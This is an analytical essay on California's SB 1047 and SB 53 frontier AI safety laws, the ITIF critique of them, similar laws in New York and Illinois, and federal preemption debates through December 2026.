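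Their evidence was that a little fine-tuning can change a model a great deal. According to leaked figures, which the staff thought roughly right, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI said its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff estimated at about 200,000 tokens. That is one token for every 65 million in the original training. Someone could therefore change a model's behaviour while staying far below the threshold for becoming responsible for it.

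The $10 million floor also introduced what looks like a drafting error. The enrolled bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was not a covered model, and it was a derivative only if it was combined with other software. Developers still had to test for the risks of modification, including fine-tuning, but the definition of a derivative left out cheap fine-tuning, which is the easiest kind to do.

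Supporters of regulation draw a different conclusion from the fact that nobody can recall an open model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* suggests that some requirements should apply to open-source models at a lower threshold, both for this reason and because other people can train them further. The abilities at issue now reach open models quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best model with downloadable weights matched the hacking abilities that the leading closed models had shown six to seven months earlier.

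## State law, federal law and the effect on innovation

Omaar also objected to a single state regulating frontier AI at all, however well the law was drafted. In February 2024, Omaar warned that SB 1047 could lead other states to write their own rules, drive AI companies out of California or abroad, and duplicate federal work.

The first two warnings fit together badly. The more states copied California, the less a company would gain by moving to another one.

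### Relocation and the privacy precedent

Wiener argued that developers could not avoid the bill by moving their headquarters out of California. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) told the two startup investors that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. A company could escape the bill only by giving up business in what he described as the world's fifth-largest economy. When OpenAI suggested in August that companies would leave, he called this a "tired argument", Fortune (2024) reported.

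Senator Scott Wiener compared the bill with California's data privacy law, which also applies to companies based elsewhere. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), technology companies had predicted an exodus over that law too, and it never happened. Wiener gave no figures, but leaving the state does not free a company from rules that apply to its business in California. The state could still lose companies' investment more slowly, because a company that sells there can put its next office or data centre in a state whose politicians it finds friendlier.

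Omaar came close to accepting Wiener's point in the October 2025 article on SB 53, *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*. Omaar wrote that even if the world's top 50 AI companies all had their headquarters in California, they would still have to obey every other state's rules. Likewise, a company that left California but kept its customers there would still have to obey California's rules, which undercuts the warning about relocation.

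Both sides cited privacy to support their positions. Wiener argued that if California had waited for Congress, its residents would still have no protection for their data. Omaar used privacy legislation as an example of how state laws on the same problem end up with different definitions, scope and enforcement.

### Duplicating federal work

Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 1047 as a way to build on federal work. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development*, NIST launched a consortium for the AI Safety Institute on the day he introduced the bill, which would help put the consortium's best practices into statute. The February text tried to do this through the duty to follow covered guidance, which Omaar thought impractical.

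Wiener's office also argued against relying on the federal government, saying that Congress was "paralyzed" and the future of President Biden's executive order on AI was "in doubt". The federal work that Omaar cited did not resolve either concern, because it was part of the Commerce Department's response to that order. The day after Omaar's article appeared, Alabama Public Radio (2024) quoted Wiener as saying that Congress had "not even come close" to passing an AI safety law.

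### The veto and ITIF's response

Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill overlapped little with Omaar's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large system would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

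Omaar's February article did not oppose compute thresholds, and the Center criticized them only after the veto. Newsom did not mention relocation or a patchwork of state laws. He also did not mention perjury or covered guidance, but legislators had already removed the perjury clause and softened the duty to follow guidance.

Omaar and Newsom were both concerned about innovation. Earlier that month Newsom had said the bill could have a "chilling effect on the industry", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. Both also pointed to the work of the AI Safety Institute. Omaar thought it made state rules unnecessary, while Newsom saw it as a source of evidence for making them. Newsom agreed with Wiener on whether California should legislate at all, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress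 did not act.

Some supporters of the bill did not believe Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing it. Mowshowitz argued that a bill covering more models would have been even more likely to be vetoed, and pointed out that Newsom had worried about the effect on industry only weeks before. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. These criticisms are compatible, since a rule can burden harmless uses of large models and still miss dangerous small ones. But the veto was an odd remedy for covering too few models, because it left California with no such rules for any model.

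In a statement published by ITIF, its vice president Daniel Castro called the veto the right decision. The statement linked to the Center's article on how the bill would hinder innovation. Castro said that the bill's safety measures were not based on evidence. He preferred targeted laws, such as those Newsom had just signed on deepfakes and digital likenesses. But he called Newsom's openness to a California-only approach "misguided". He warned that conflicting state laws would slow American companies while Chinese ones advanced, and he asked Congress to preempt future state AI laws.

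Castro praised California's deepfake laws, but the preemption he wanted, taken literally, would have stopped the state from passing any more of them. Omaar wanted national standards to replace state ones. Castro said that Congress should decide these issues, but he did not make preemption depend on Congress setting any standards.

### Omaar's case against SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Wiener then revised SB 53 to follow their recommendations more closely, according to *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025). Newsom signed it in late September, and it took effect in January 2026.

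The law covers companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must disclose information about a model before releasing it and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights and give whistleblowers an anonymous channel. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

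Omaar approved of much of SB 53. Incident reports let regulators learn from real failures, and whistleblower protections give employees a legally safe way to report imminent risks. Omaar also preferred the law's approach to that of SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits against "rigid safety mandates". Under SB 53, companies write and publish their own frameworks, and public and market pressure helps enforce them.

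Omaar overstated this contrast, since the enrolled version of SB 1047 also let developers write their own safety protocols and required them to take reasonable care rather than follow a fixed list of measures.

Outside audits have since gained support. Illinois adopted them in July 2026, in a bill that OpenAI and Anthropic supported, according to the Daily Herald. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

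Despite the praise, Omaar concluded that "no version" of the California law could foster innovation nationally. AI companies operate across the country, so they must follow every state's law. Omaar expected other states to imitate the idea of SB 53 but not "clone the details". Companies would then face conflicting duties and spend money on compliance that they could have spent on research. Better drafting in California could not solve this, because the harm came from differences between states. Omaar thought the same provisions might have done more good than harm in a federal law.

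Omaar claimed that state action harms innovation "by definition", but the argument depends on a forecast of what other states will do. If they copy California closely, a company can use one framework in all of them and avoid most of the extra cost. The effect also depends on company size. *SB 53 FAQs* acknowledges that a patchwork of state laws could drive small developers out of business, but says SB 53 is unlikely to cause that problem. The law's heavier duties apply only to companies with large revenues, which can better afford the paperwork.

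### New York and Illinois

New York was the first test of the forecast. Its legislature passed a Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that was stricter than SB 53. The bill prohibited deploying models that posed unreasonable risks of death or injury and set higher fines. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version much closer to California's. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, report that this version borrows many of SB 53's key definitions and copies its text directly in many places.

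Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law whose definitions and thresholds closely match those of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its audit requirement takes effect a year after the rest of the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
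|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports to the state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | New protections | No new protections | Additional internal reporting duties |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Administration | Existing agencies | New office that can add transparency rules | No explicit power to write further rules |

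Omaar's forecast was mostly wrong about these laws. The states copied the details, including the definitions and thresholds that determine whom the law covers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, still see an "emerging patchwork", while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". The second description fits better for now, but the laws could diverge if New York's office adds requirements or other states follow Illinois on audits.

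State laws vary more outside frontier safety. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) lists a Texas ban on developing certain harmful AI systems, a California rule on training data, a Colorado law that replaced an earlier one on algorithmic bias, and an Idaho law on chatbots and child safety. This is fragmentation of a kind, although many of these laws address different problems instead of setting conflicting rules for the same one.

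SB 1047 might not have led other states to adopt such similar laws. New York and Illinois converged on a law that mainly requires disclosure, and Phillips-Robins and Singer think Hochul probably moved towards it because it was less likely to provoke the industry. SB 1047 was stricter and would not have had that appeal. Other states might have copied it anyway, as the original RAISE Act suggests, or written milder laws of their own.

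### Compliance costs since January 2026

SB 53 appears to cost companies little so far. Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote in February 2026 that developers did not yet face the large extra burden that supporters of preemption had expected. But they gave no cost figures, and when they wrote, SB 53 had been in effect for about a month and New York's law had not taken effect.

Bullock gives the example of Elon Musk's company xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare framework that describes its safety practices in general terms. Complying this way costs little, partly because the law requires so little, but the document gives the public very little information.

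OpenAI's behaviour also suggests that companies can tolerate such laws. Tran reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, as Meta and Google did, but supported the stricter Illinois bill in 2026. It would probably not have done so if it had found California's law ruinous. However, OpenAI may have preferred a bill modelled on California's to whatever Illinois might otherwise have written.

The evidence on costs does not show whether companies have moved. Finding out would require comparing where they put staff, offices and data centres before and after the law took effect, which neither Phillips-Robins and Singer nor Bullock attempts.

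SB 53's low cost does not show that SB 1047 would have cost little. SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety methods and then holds them to what they have published. SB 1047 would also have required outside audits and a shutdown capability, and it could have kept a model off the market. Tran names Brooks and the venture capitalist Martin Casado among the SB 1047 opponents who praised SB 53 as more balanced. Experience with SB 53 so far still counts against Omaar's broader claim that any state law on frontier AI, however well drafted, must harm innovation.

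### Congress and the White House

Wiener had doubted that Biden's executive order would last, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Eleven months earlier, Omaar had cited work done under the order as evidence of federal action. The AI Safety Institute continued despite the revocation, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

For the next year or so, federal politicians put more effort into stopping state rules than into writing national ones. Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Bullock says would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing". The proposal was much closer to Castro's request than to Omaar's. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

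Trump tried again by executive order in December 2025. He promised federal rules and draft legislation, and directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard that would override state laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the commission has that authority. They also note that a leaked draft of the order called SB 53 burdensome, but the published version did not.

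The administration changed course after Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. An executive order signed around the start of June called for voluntary pre-release tests of frontier models under the National Security Agency. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime and criticises the lack of due process. Under SB 1047, California would have had to ask a court to stop a model.

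Washington had now acted forcefully, but case by case. Companies still lacked the national standards that Omaar wanted.

Congress came closer to Omaar's proposal on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Mollenkamp explains in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that the draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo outside checks twice a year. In return, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

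The draft is evidence against Omaar's warning that SB 53 would become the left-most position in the federal debate and make Republicans less willing to adopt its ideas. Eight months after that warning, a leading Republican supporter of preemption put his name to a bill that, according to Bullock, took some of its transparency provisions almost verbatim from SB 53.

Bullock agrees with Omaar that the federal government is better equipped for this work. The Commerce Department could write detailed rules and license auditors. Illinois law sets only vague standards for auditors, and the companies being audited will choose and pay them, so auditors may compete by being lenient. But Bullock still thinks the draft would do more harm than good. Its preemption clause might override some child-safety laws, and it would stop states from responding to new dangers over the next three years. He would accept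 a narrower deal in which Congress replaced only the state frontier safety laws with stronger federal equivalents.

Preemption then lost ground:

- In July, Obernolte and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which still aimed to avoid a patchwork through uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
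- In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a Senate draft that combined preemption with a duty of care for AI companies, an idea close to SB 1047's reasonable care.
- That month Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including SB 1047's sponsor the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked senators to let states go beyond any federal minimum.

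By 4 December, three serious frontier AI bills were before Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that none would preempt stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

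Omaar called Wiener wrong to doubt that federal action was likely, but nearly three years later Congress had passed none of these bills. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act immediately, most of its measures would not take effect until mid-2028.
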